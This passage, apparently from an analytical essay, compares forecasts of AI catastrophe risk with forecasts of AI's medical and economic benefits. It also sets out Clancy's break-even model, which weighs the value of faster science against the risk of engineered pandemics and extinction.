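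For AIRO, it hardly matters whether we use the median or the mean. The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of about 5.25%. It matters more whether the four forecasts are independent. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have made strongly correlated errors on questions with known answers, even though different companies built them, and AIRO's four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging all four is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may also find the human forecasts through web searches, though they evidently don't just copy them, since their median of 6% is three times LEAP's 2%.

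Adding more AI forecasters does not necessarily improve a forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. There was no statistically significant difference between the professionals and a team of the ten best programs, but a team of all 274 programs did far worse.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts think the best superforecasters still do better than AI on conditional questions. Models have also tended to underestimate AI, as humans do. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before OpenAI announced its solution.

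A forecast of AI catastrophe under faster progress has both weaknesses. The forecast for 2030 from AIRO's models rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, if AI's score on a general index of capabilities is at the upper end of the models' predicted range over the next six months. LEAP's rapid scenario assumes much faster progress than this, so the two increases are not comparable.

AIRO also forecasts harm from human-caused epidemics and from cyber incidents, which would be more useful for studying misuse. But these forecasts cover cumulative harm, and cyber incidents that kill nobody can reach every threshold through economic damage. The epidemic forecasts also include accidental outbreaks if "human-caused" means what it did in the institute's earlier surveys.

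### Why use the numbers at all

People who stop putting probabilities on catastrophe still make decisions that imply them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would help prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the safeguard lowers the yearly risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. Officials may rely on that assumption without ever discussing it, and then nobody can check it against LEAP or any other source.

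Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison is good evidence that the cost of an event can be estimated before it happens. It is less helpful on probability, because an insurer can estimate the damage a particular bomb would do to a particular building far more reliably than whether anyone will plant it.

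An explicit number can also do harm. People who would dismiss "experts are worried" may treat 21% as a measurement, although the Delphi study describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. If a newspaper reports the number without its definition, that may be worse than reporting no number. This is a reason to publish the estimate with its definition, the spread of answers and the averaging method. A reader who thinks LEAP's experts are too relaxed about rapid progress, or that misuse accounts for only a twentieth of the danger, can then change that assumption and recalculate.

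## Forecasts of the medical and economic gains

The LEAP panel's experts have also forecast the benefits of AI, using the same slow and rapid scenarios as in their forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, from June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

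The difference between rapid and slow progress, 1.15 million lives a year, is almost a hundred times Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 added deaths a year from AI-enabled epidemics. If the difference grew steadily from zero in 2026, it would add up to about 14 million lives by 2050. Superforecasters and the public expect a smaller difference. Deaths fall by 850,000 even under slow progress, so comparing rapid progress with today would overstate its benefit by almost three-quarters.

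Life expectancy in the United States is now 79 years. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 under slow AI progress and 95 under rapid AI progress. The ten-year gap is hard to add to a count of deaths, because living longer postpones death rather than preventing it, and the extra years mostly come in old age. Many forecasters expect people with higher incomes to gain the most.

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 14 years at 5%. The experts expect a smaller change in developing economies, from 4.4% growth in 2025 to nearly 6% in 2050. Some forecasters argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and leave poorer ones without their usual route to better-paid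 work. This is hard to reconcile with the health forecasts, because several forecasters expected AI to reduce deaths partly by reducing poverty.

Medians can understate benefits as well as harms. After 20 years, an economy is 2.7 times its original size at 5% annual growth and 6.7 times at 10%. If there is a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth and growth is otherwise 5%, the economy's average size after 20 years is about 3.1 times the original, or 15% more than the median.

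The experts doubt that any of this would make people more satisfied with their lives. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6 regardless of the pace of AI, and none is above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 had hardly moved the average. But an average that barely changes during a pandemic that killed millions is a poor way to detect large benefits or harms. It also covers only the living, so preventing a million deaths would scarcely change it. The flat forecast is a reason to doubt that extra income does much for people in rich countries, but it is little evidence of how much the lives saved are worth.

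### What $450 a month measures

In Wave 10, experts and superforecasters also predicted how much money American chatbot users would say they needed to receive to give up AI for a month, which economists call willingness to accept. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted an average of about $450 a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year. With rapid AI progress, they expected $1,500 a month by 2030.

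Willingness to accept, the amount people would need to be paid to give up a product, includes value that GDP leaves out. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription adds $20 a month to GDP, even if the subscriber gets hundreds of dollars' worth of help from it. In experiments in 2019, participants valued search engines at $17,530 a year and email at $8,414, although differences in method make these figures only loosely comparable with those for AI.

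The average may not reflect how much a typical user values AI. If nine people would give up AI for $50 a month and the tenth would want $4,050, the average is $450. The forecasters expected a minority of heavy users to dominate the result. Some users may also ask for a lot because their colleagues and competitors would still have AI. If everyone lost access together, the average loss per person might be less than $450 a month.

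Adding this figure to the value of lives saved also tends to overstate the benefit of chatbots relative to the harm from deaths. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for safety, and they can't pay more than they have. The chatbot figure is based on willingness to accept, which usually gives higher values because people can demand any amount to give something up.

Most importantly, the $450 is the value of AI that people already have. They would keep that AI if further progress halted, so the $450 is not a cost of a halt.

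### Economists expect less growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to a panel with many more economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this.

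Participants forecast the US economy first without any assumption about AI, then under three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

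On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
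| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about the next few years, but the AI experts expect much more growth from rapid progress by the late 2040s than the economists do. LEAP's 5% is close to the AI experts' figure, perhaps because most of its panel also works on AI or AI policy.

Most economists gave at least even odds that AI would make moderate or rapid progress, yet they forecast overall growth only slightly above the official projections of about 2%. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

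One extra percentage point of growth would still add $300 billion to yearly income after a single year in a US economy of about $30 trillion, and the gain builds up if the faster growth continues. The US health department values preventing a death at $14.1 million, so $300 billion a year is worth as much as preventing 21,000 deaths a year. The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast.

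The typical household would see much less of this gain. The economists' median forecast for median household income in 2050 is $100,000 with rapid progress, only 7% more than their overall forecast of $93,175. With rapid progress, they expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, compared with 75% in their overall forecast and 71% in 2023. Their forecasts also imply that the workforce would have about 10 million fewer people in 2050 under rapid progress than under slow progress. The extra GDP alone therefore shows little about who benefits, which matters because an extra dollar helps a rich household less.

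Karger and colleagues also tested why forecasters disagree, and found that most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve. Economists who expect the same AI progress can therefore still disagree about growth, and faster progress on AI tests won't settle the dispute.

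This also limits how much forecasters' past mistakes about AI should change the growth estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The slow scenario has probably become less likely since economists gave it a 39% chance. But even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point.

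### From 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, but 12 are below three.

The lowest forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that are worth automating within ten years, the average cost saving, and the share of costs that goes to labour. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as high. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

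| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is higher, though never by more than a factor of three, and the differences multiply. Both estimates rely on judgements about the AI of around 2023, which could do far less than current models. They are better read as estimates of what that generation of AI could add as businesses adopt it than as forecasts of what AI will add by the 2030s.

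At the other end, a model from Epoch AI predicts growth of 30% a year. In this model, companies invest in computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. Output rises, and companies invest part of it in more computing power. Machines can multiply much faster than human workers, so growth speeds up until few tasks still depend on people. Cunningham quotes the lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

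Some economists also model a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI and other technologies. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that this loop matters little before 2030. In their model, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% even when AI advances very quickly, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. They consider this estimate a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

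Their paper, from Anthropic's research institute, compares three scenarios without giving any of them a probability. By 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the 32% scenario, unemployment would also reach nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 45%.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will raise productivity. In the model, the median answers imply that GDP will be about 8% higher by 2030. But when Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly, the answer was only 2.4% a year. The samples differ, but the way the questions were asked may also help explain the gap. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy,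 or they may think of obstacles the model leaves out.

### How AI would save lives

A new drug has to pass small safety trials, trials of whether it works, and then large trials before regulators approve it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters, who are often more cautious about AI, predicted 45% for 2040.

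Forecasters with high estimates pointed out that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in early safety tests. Others replied that the advantage had disappeared in the next phase, when researchers test whether a drug works. One forecaster noted in summer 2025 that approval typically takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered the final phase.

If a drug takes four years to discover and ten to test and approve, AI that made discovery instant would cut the wait for patients from 14 years to ten. AI could help more by picking better drug candidates. If one in five drugs entering trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. Faster discovery can't double the number of medicines unless companies also run more trials.

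A 25% share of sales would not mean that AI had saved a proportionate number of lives. Some AI-discovered drugs will replace drugs that work almost as well, and some forecasters expected many of the new drugs to treat rare diseases. Researchers would also have found some of them without AI.

Discovering a better vaccine may not be the main obstacle to preventing tuberculosis. Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026) says the disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024. The only approved vaccine is over a century old and gives limited protection to adolescents and adults, who spread most of the infection. Two new vaccines are already in development and mostly still need testing, manufacture and distribution.

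Better diagnosis of tuberculosis could save lives sooner, because treatment already exists. *TB is back as top infectious killer. AI can change that*, an opinion article in Devex, puts the number of undiagnosed cases at 2.9 million a year and argues that AI could help find them. As an illustration, if AI-assisted screening found a million of these people each year and treatment saved one in five, it would prevent 200,000 deaths a year. That gain depends on clinics having the drugs to treat the people they diagnose.

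Many LEAP forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths in the near term. They blamed weak health systems and poverty for the many deaths from diseases that medicine can already treat or prevent. AI might still help by making poor countries richer, but GESDA's *Pathogen biology* notes that AI expertise and infrastructure are concentrated in rich Western countries.

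Estimates for programmes that do not depend on AI suggest how much delivery matters. Imperial College London (2025) projects that reducing undernutrition in Southeast Asia could prevent 2.5 million tuberculosis deaths over 15 years, or about 167,000 a year. It also cites an estimate that spending $140.6 billion on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria from 2027 to 2029 could save 23 million lives, at about $6,100 each. That is 7.7 million lives a year, three times as many as these diseases now kill. The estimate must therefore assume that much of today's treatment and prevention would stop without this spending, so the 23 million include lives that existing programmes already save.

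Governments could pay for much of this without better AI. AI could still help, since governments may not pay, and cheaper diagnosis or care would make the same budget go further. But if patients go untreated because of poor funding, a more capable model will not remove that obstacle.

### Better models or wider use of existing ones

If work on more capable models stopped, hospitals and companies could still adopt existing ones, so only the benefits that require better models would be lost. Neither Wave 10 nor the survey by Karger and colleagues measures those benefits separately. Their scenarios specify how capable AI becomes, and the results differ between scenarios because of both better models and wider use.

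Generative AI assisted with about 3% of US work hours in 2024. The economists expect this share to reach 25% by 2050 under slow AI progress and 62% under rapid progress. Use would grow less than half as much under slow progress, but it would still rise more than sevenfold. Some of that growth would presumably happen even if models stopped improving, so the forecasts don't separate the effect of better models from that of wider adoption.

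Korinek and colleagues' model treats the reach of AI and its use as separate inputs, so it can roughly separate their contributions to the gains. In the scenario with the smallest gains, AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks, and people use it in 20% of the cases where it could help. In the scenario with the largest gains, AI can affect 50% of tasks, people use it in 60% of those cases, and each use saves far more. The MIT Stone Center's simplified version of the model multiplies these inputs. Combining them in new ways gives the following productivity gains by 2030.

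| | Used in 20% of cases | Used in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable AI | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| More capable AI | 4.8% | 14.4% |

From a baseline of 0.7%, wider use alone adds 1.4 percentage points and better AI alone adds 4.1. Together they add 13.7 points, because better AI adds more when more people use it. More than half of that total appears only when both change, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

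On these numbers, better AI matters more than wider use, and stopping at the lower capability level would give up most of the largest gain. But Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to illustrate a range of possible futures. Models from late 2026 may already be more capable than the first row assumes, in which case wider use could achieve more without further progress. Better models are also often more reliable and easier to use, so improving them is one way to get more people to use them. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek stresses that even amazing AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it.

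The split probably differs by type of medical benefit. Many deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria are preventable with existing medicine, so saving a large share of the 1.15 million lives a year may depend more on money and delivery than on frontier models. A life expectancy of 95 is higher than any country's today, so reaching it would probably take new treatments. Some forecasters thought the United States could achieve the smaller gains expected under slow progress by catching up with places such as Monaco and San Marino.

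Drug discovery falls somewhere in between. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether older statistical methods count as "AI", and some of the drugs in the 25% forecast may come from specialised tools rather than the general-purpose models at issue in debates about misuse. Restricting only the most capable general models might not affect much of that work. But the rapid scenario includes AI researchers that do years of work in months, and today's tools cannot do the work of such researchers.

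Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be. He runs Anthropic, which profits from selling AI, but he also writes that market forces make many of the benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail them. If he is right, those benefits would arrive under most of the policies now under discussion, and the harm from a slower pace would be the delay. Under the 2050 forecasts, each year of delay at that point would mean up to 1.15 million preventable deaths, and fewer if wider use of existing models had already saved some of those lives.

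## A break-even model of science and engineered pandemics

Delaying new technology postpones its dangers as well as its benefits. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) models both and calculates how deadly engineered pandemics would have to become before a year of scientific progress did more harm than good. Clancy, an economist, ran a programme to make science more productive at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, where some people worried that faster science might be dangerous.

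In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he describes the kind of case that worried them. Suppose his grants put science a year ahead over a decade. Researchers then discover a cheap genetic engineering method in year nine instead of year ten, and anyone could use it to start a pandemic. If an AI able to defend against such attacks arrives in year ten, the grants have created a year of danger.

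The model covers science in general and leaves out the risks of AI itself, because companies drive AI progress largely outside the academic institutions that such grants would affect. AI matters to the argument only because it might make engineered viruses easier to produce, or might one day end the danger they pose.

### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as a "time of perils" begins. From then on, small groups can engineer deadly viruses, and everyone has an extra yearly chance *d* of dying from one. The parent can't prevent the time of perils, but can delay it by a year by pausing science for a year.

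Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If a life has value *U*, the child's expected loss is *d* × *U*. A child who dies will have no children, so the grandchild's life is also at stake and the total expected loss is 2*dU*. In return, the year of science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction *x* through higher income and *y* through better health. The parent should be indifferent when 2*d* = *x* + *y*.

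To estimate *x*, Clancy assumes that a year of science raises income by 0.25% in every later year. He values a year of healthy life at 2 units and assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so the extra income adds 0.0025 units a year, or 0.125% of the value of a healthy year. To estimate *y*, he uses world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He credits science with 56% of the rise, which makes *y* about 0.26%. Half the sum of *x* and *y* is 0.19%, so science is worth having if the perils kill less than 0.19% of people a year.

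The 56% is partly a guess, but he thinks the result is probably right to within a factor of two. The result depends little on the value of a life. A value of two units makes a year of life worth about twice a person's yearly income, while the US health department's figures imply about seven times. Using seven lowers the break-even level only to 0.15%, because most of the benefit of science is longer life, which also becomes more valuable.

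### The full model

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive now or later, with and without a one-year pause in science. The benefits of science arrive slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. He expects the perils to begin sooner, after about 15 years, and a virus can cross borders within weeks.

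He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends can no longer be used to predict the effects of a pause. For example, advanced AI might transform the economy, or a disaster might end civilisation. The perils last until such a change, which takes 50 years on average. Delaying the perils by a year creates a 2% chance that the change comes first and they never start. Since 2% of 50 years is one year, the delay reduces the expected time in danger by one year.

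In symbols, the value of a year of science is:

V(science) − V(pause) = −d·n·Δ + N·L₀·(G − g)/(1 − d) + N·u·(L₁ − L₀/(1 − d)) + N·G·(L₁² − L₀²/(1 − d))

Here n is today's population, and Δ is the welfare per person now alive between the start of the perils and the arrival of the benefits. N is the expected population when the benefits arrive, and u is each person's yearly welfare then. L₁ is the number of future life years per person at that point if science continues. L₀ is the number if science pauses, before adjusting for the year of danger the pause avoids, and dividing by 1 − d makes that adjustment. G is yearly income growth from technology (1%), and g is the growth in the one year the pause affects (0.75%).

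The table shows what each part contributes per dollar spent on science. A value of 1 is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Part of the equation | In words | No perils | Perils at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d·n·Δ | Deaths before the benefits arrive | 0 | −127 |
| N·L₀·(G − g)/(1 − d) | Higher income | 68 | 56 |
| N·u·(L₁ − L₀/(1 − d)) | Better health, minus the extra year of danger | 175 | 34 |
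| N·G·(L₁² − L₀²/(1 − d)) | Extra weight for life years in a richer future | 88 | 37 |
| Total | | 331 | 0 |

The total reaches zero when the perils kill an extra 0.1545% of people a year, about 12 million at today's population. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity about every 320 years would have the same average toll. The break-even level was 0.2–0.5% in an earlier version of the paper, and Clancy's forum summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, still gives those figures.

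In this version, better health permanently raises population growth, so much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise never exist. Clancy therefore built another version in which the number of births is fixed and medical progress gradually slows. The return on science without the perils falls from 331 to 69, but the break-even level falls only to 0.1315%, because the harm from the perils shrinks too. Timing also makes little difference. If the perils would begin next year unless science paused, the break-even level in the simpler version would be 0.132%.

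### From tournament forecasts to a yearly death rate

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses the 2022 tournament's forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Some participants may have given a low chance for 2100 because they expected AI to transform the world first. He corrects for this by estimating the chance of a pandemic without such a transformation, which raises the experts' figure for 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6% and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.2%.

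He then fits a yearly risk to the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, assuming that it jumps once, in the late 2030s. To estimate deaths, he uses the participants' forecasts of even worse pandemics. He assumes that a pandemic in the range of 1% to 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such a pandemic before the perils | 0.04% | 0.18% |
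| Yearly chance during the perils | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Yearly chance of dying in one before the perils | 0.0020% | 0.0075% |
| Yearly chance of dying in one during the perils | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Added mortality (*d*) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |

At today's population, the superforecasters' estimates imply about 170,000 added deaths a year, and the experts' imply 3.1 million. The break-even level is 63 to 74 times the superforecasters' figure, depending on the version of the model, and three to four times the experts'. If the experts are right, the perils would remove almost a third of the value of science, but science would still be clearly worth having.

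### When humanity might not recover

So far the calculation leaves out everything after the current era. This is reasonable if humanity reaches that future either way, but extinction would prevent it. Extinction accounts for only about 8% of the added mortality the superforecasters predict, but nearly three-fifths of what the experts predict. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.0229% a year, or one in 4,375, and the superforecasters' imply 0.00016%, or one in 625,000.

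The experts' figure for the risk is therefore about 140 times as high. The gap is wider than in the original forecasts because the experts thought AI was more likely to transform the world, so Clancy's correction for AI raises their figure much more.

With extinction included, the value of a year of science is roughly:

V(science) − V(pause) − dₓ·V*

Here dₓ is the yearly extinction risk and V* is the value of everything after the current era. The exact formula multiplies the last term by (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − dₓ)), where p is the 98% chance that the current era continues for another year. This factor is about 0.99 using the experts' figures and even closer to 1 using the superforecasters'.

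Clancy measures V* in years of present welfare, meaning the welfare of everyone now alive over one year. With fixed births and the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about eight days of present welfare. A one-in-4,375 chance of losing 95 years of present welfare is also an expected loss of about eight days, so if the future is worth more than 95 years, a year of science does more harm than good in expectation.

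| Value of the future above which a pause is better | Simpler version | Fixed births |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' extinction risk | 90,964 years | 18,967 years |
| Experts' extinction risk | 472 years | 95 years |

Clancy uses the example of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects a civilisation of about 10 billion people to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Five centuries of such a population would be worth about 625 years of present welfare. That is enough to favour a pause on the experts' figures in both versions, but far too little on the superforecasters' figures. Higher incomes would raise the value slowly, with each year worth about 2.2 times as much if people were ten times as rich.

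### When a pause comes too late

A pause can help only if it delays the perils. Researchers may already have published the knowledge an attacker needs, in which case the danger will arrive once AI makes that knowledge easier to use. Pausing academic biology would then give up its benefits without preventing any attacks.

In this "too late" case, science has a positive return at any level of danger short of certain death for everyone. Using the experts' mortality figures, a dollar spent on science is worth 305 in the simpler version, compared with 227 if a pause could still stop the perils from beginning next year. The return still falls as the danger rises, because fewer people survive to enjoy the benefits. The possibility of extinction doesn't change the conclusion, because its probability is the same with or without a pause.

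### Getting through the danger sooner

Critics can also object that in the main model, science can create new dangers but never remove them. Clancy notes that researchers have responded quickly to biological threats. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers were related to Covid-19, and the number of clinical trials was high even for a disease that deadly. Even after the correction for AI, the experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls after 2050, from 0.41% to 0.13%.

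If science both starts and ends the perils, faster science can shorten them. Suppose it takes 30 years of research at the current pace to get from the first dangerous methods to adequate defences. Research that is 10% faster would take about 27. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that faster economic growth may be safer because richer societies spend more on safety. The argument is weaker if AI or something else is likely to end the danger soon anyway, because waiting might then avoid the perils altogether.

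Clancy also tests a more modest possibility, that an extra year of science brings the perils forward by a year but makes each year of them 0.26% less deadly, matching its effect on ordinary mortality. This raises the break-even level in the simpler version from 0.1545% to 0.1835%. But the perils last 50 years on average, so adding a year increases exposure by 2%. To reduce the total risk of extinction, the extra year of science would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%, roughly eight times as much as assumed here.

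Another reason he expects science to favour defence is that new technology is expensive, so governments and large companies get it years before small groups do, and faster science widens their lead. AI could erode this lead by giving small groups earlier access. The lead also doesn't guarantee protection. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually quickly, but the pandemic still caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021.

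A smaller pandemic would probably serve as a warning before one that could end humanity, because by the experts' figures only about one in 25 engineered pandemics during the perils causes extinction. It is much harder to say whether a warning would lead to good enough defences.

### Whose forecasts to believe

The conclusion about mortality would hold even if the experts' forecasts were off by a factor of three. The conclusion about extinction depends on which group is right, and both groups come from a single tournament that included few biosecurity experts.

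Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, for three reasons. First, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Second, pessimism seems to carry over between unrelated subjects. The third of participants most worried about AI gave natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts a 0.14% chance, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third. Finally, in a 2014 study, experts' forecasts of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022 added up to 2.75 attacks at the midpoint of their ranges and 1.23 at the low end, but there was apparently one attack.

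The evidence about pessimism is the most persuasive, because worrying about AI should not raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact. The same evidence could instead mean that superforecasters are too optimistic, though Clancy points out that they get more feedback on their mistakes. The attack record is weak evidence, because even if the true average were 2.75 attacks, there would be one or none about a quarter of the time.

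Predicting other people's forecasts is also a doubtful test, because someone who holds the most common view and assumes that others share it will do well whether or not the view is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the organisers are still testing whether this skill indicates reliable long-range forecasts. They plan to compare accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so the best evidence is decades away.

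The Unjournal, which pays researchers to evaluate papers publicly, commissioned three evaluations of Clancy's work. Its *Grant Proposal* reports that expert evaluators were also not convinced by the preference for superforecasters.

Clancy replies to critics of the tournament that anyone who rejects its forecasts should justify an alternative. That is a fair defence of using the tournament, but the model uses only each group's median forecast. If one superforecaster in ten agreed with the experts about extinction, the superforecasters' mean risk would be about 15 times their median. In the version of the model with fixed births, a pause would then be better if the future were worth more than about 1,200 years of present welfare, instead of 19,000.

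Clancy estimates a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that it is not too late for slowing science to help, and a 50% chance that science cannot shorten the dangerous period. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concludes that funders should treat speeding up science and reducing biological risks as separate goals, usually without worrying about how one affects the other.

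Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance does not settle the matter, because the losses could be much larger than the gains. Multiplying the 6% by the experts' extinction risk gives about a one in 70,000 chance of extinction for the extra year. In the version of the model with fixed births, a year of science is worth roughly ten days of present welfare, so a pause would be better if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This leaves out any extinction risk that faster science might remove. Clancy avoids such calculations because he distrusts models so far beyond historical experience. That is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 2,000, but a funder who speeds up science is still betting that the future is worth less than some figure of this kind, or that the risk is lower.

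### How much the far future counts

The evaluators also criticised the paper for treating its discount rate inconsistently and justifying it poorly. The 2% yearly chance of a changed world acts as a discount rate within the current era. Effects in year 15, when the perils begin, keep 74% of their weight, while effects in year 74, when the benefits arrive, keep only 22%. A lower rate therefore favours science if extinction is impossible.

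When extinction is included, a lower discount rate on the future after the current era favours a pause. Clancy lets readers choose the value of that future, and calculates which discount rates match his break-even values if life continues much as it is now. With fixed births, the break-even rate is 1.4% a year on the experts' figures and 0.05% on the superforecasters'. US government guidance from 2023 recommends rates as low as 1.1% for very long-run effects, and a rate that low would favour a pause if the experts' figures are right.

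A commenter on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* argued that even a 1% annual discount rate is absurd over long periods, because it implies that people 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better meal to the existence of today's civilisation. Others replied that those people could not have known which of their actions would affect us, and that a discount rate reflects this ignorance. The commenter answered that extinction is an exception, because we can be fairly confident that it would still mean less human welfare billions of years later. This is persuasive, although it doesn't show that the lost future would have been long or good.

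Uncertainty about the right discount rate is also a poor reason to use a constant one. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. A benefit 1,000 years away then has an average weight of about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Discounting at the average rate of 1.05% would give it a weight of less than 0.003%. Someone unsure about the rate should therefore use a lower one for more distant years.

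Another commenter defended discounting by arguing that future people will be richer and so gain less from extra money, but withdrew the point after someone replied that it doesn't apply to survival. The critic also argued that settling space could make the population thousands of times larger. Ten years with 10,000 times as many people would be worth about 100,000 years of present welfare, more than any of the break-even values. Clancy notes that, without discounting, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth a million years. But these estimates depend on the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of people, which many philosophers and members of the public reject.

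### The missing AI risk

The evaluators' other main criticism was that Clancy counts all the benefits of science while neglecting AI risk. His answer, that companies drive AI progress, is reasonable for grants to academic biology but less convincing for science as a whole. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explains that large language models became possible because demand for video games led to highly parallel chips and because people put huge amounts of text online for unrelated reasons. If ordinary research speeds up AI in similarly indirect ways, a pause in science would also delay some of AI's dangers and benefits, and the break-even level of 0.13–0.15% includes neither.

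## The same sum for frontier AI, and what a pause would change

Clancy left out AI risk, but his break-even level is still a useful first check on the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics. The sums below are illustrations that combine figures from separate studies, none of which makes the comparison itself.

### A thousandth of the break-even level

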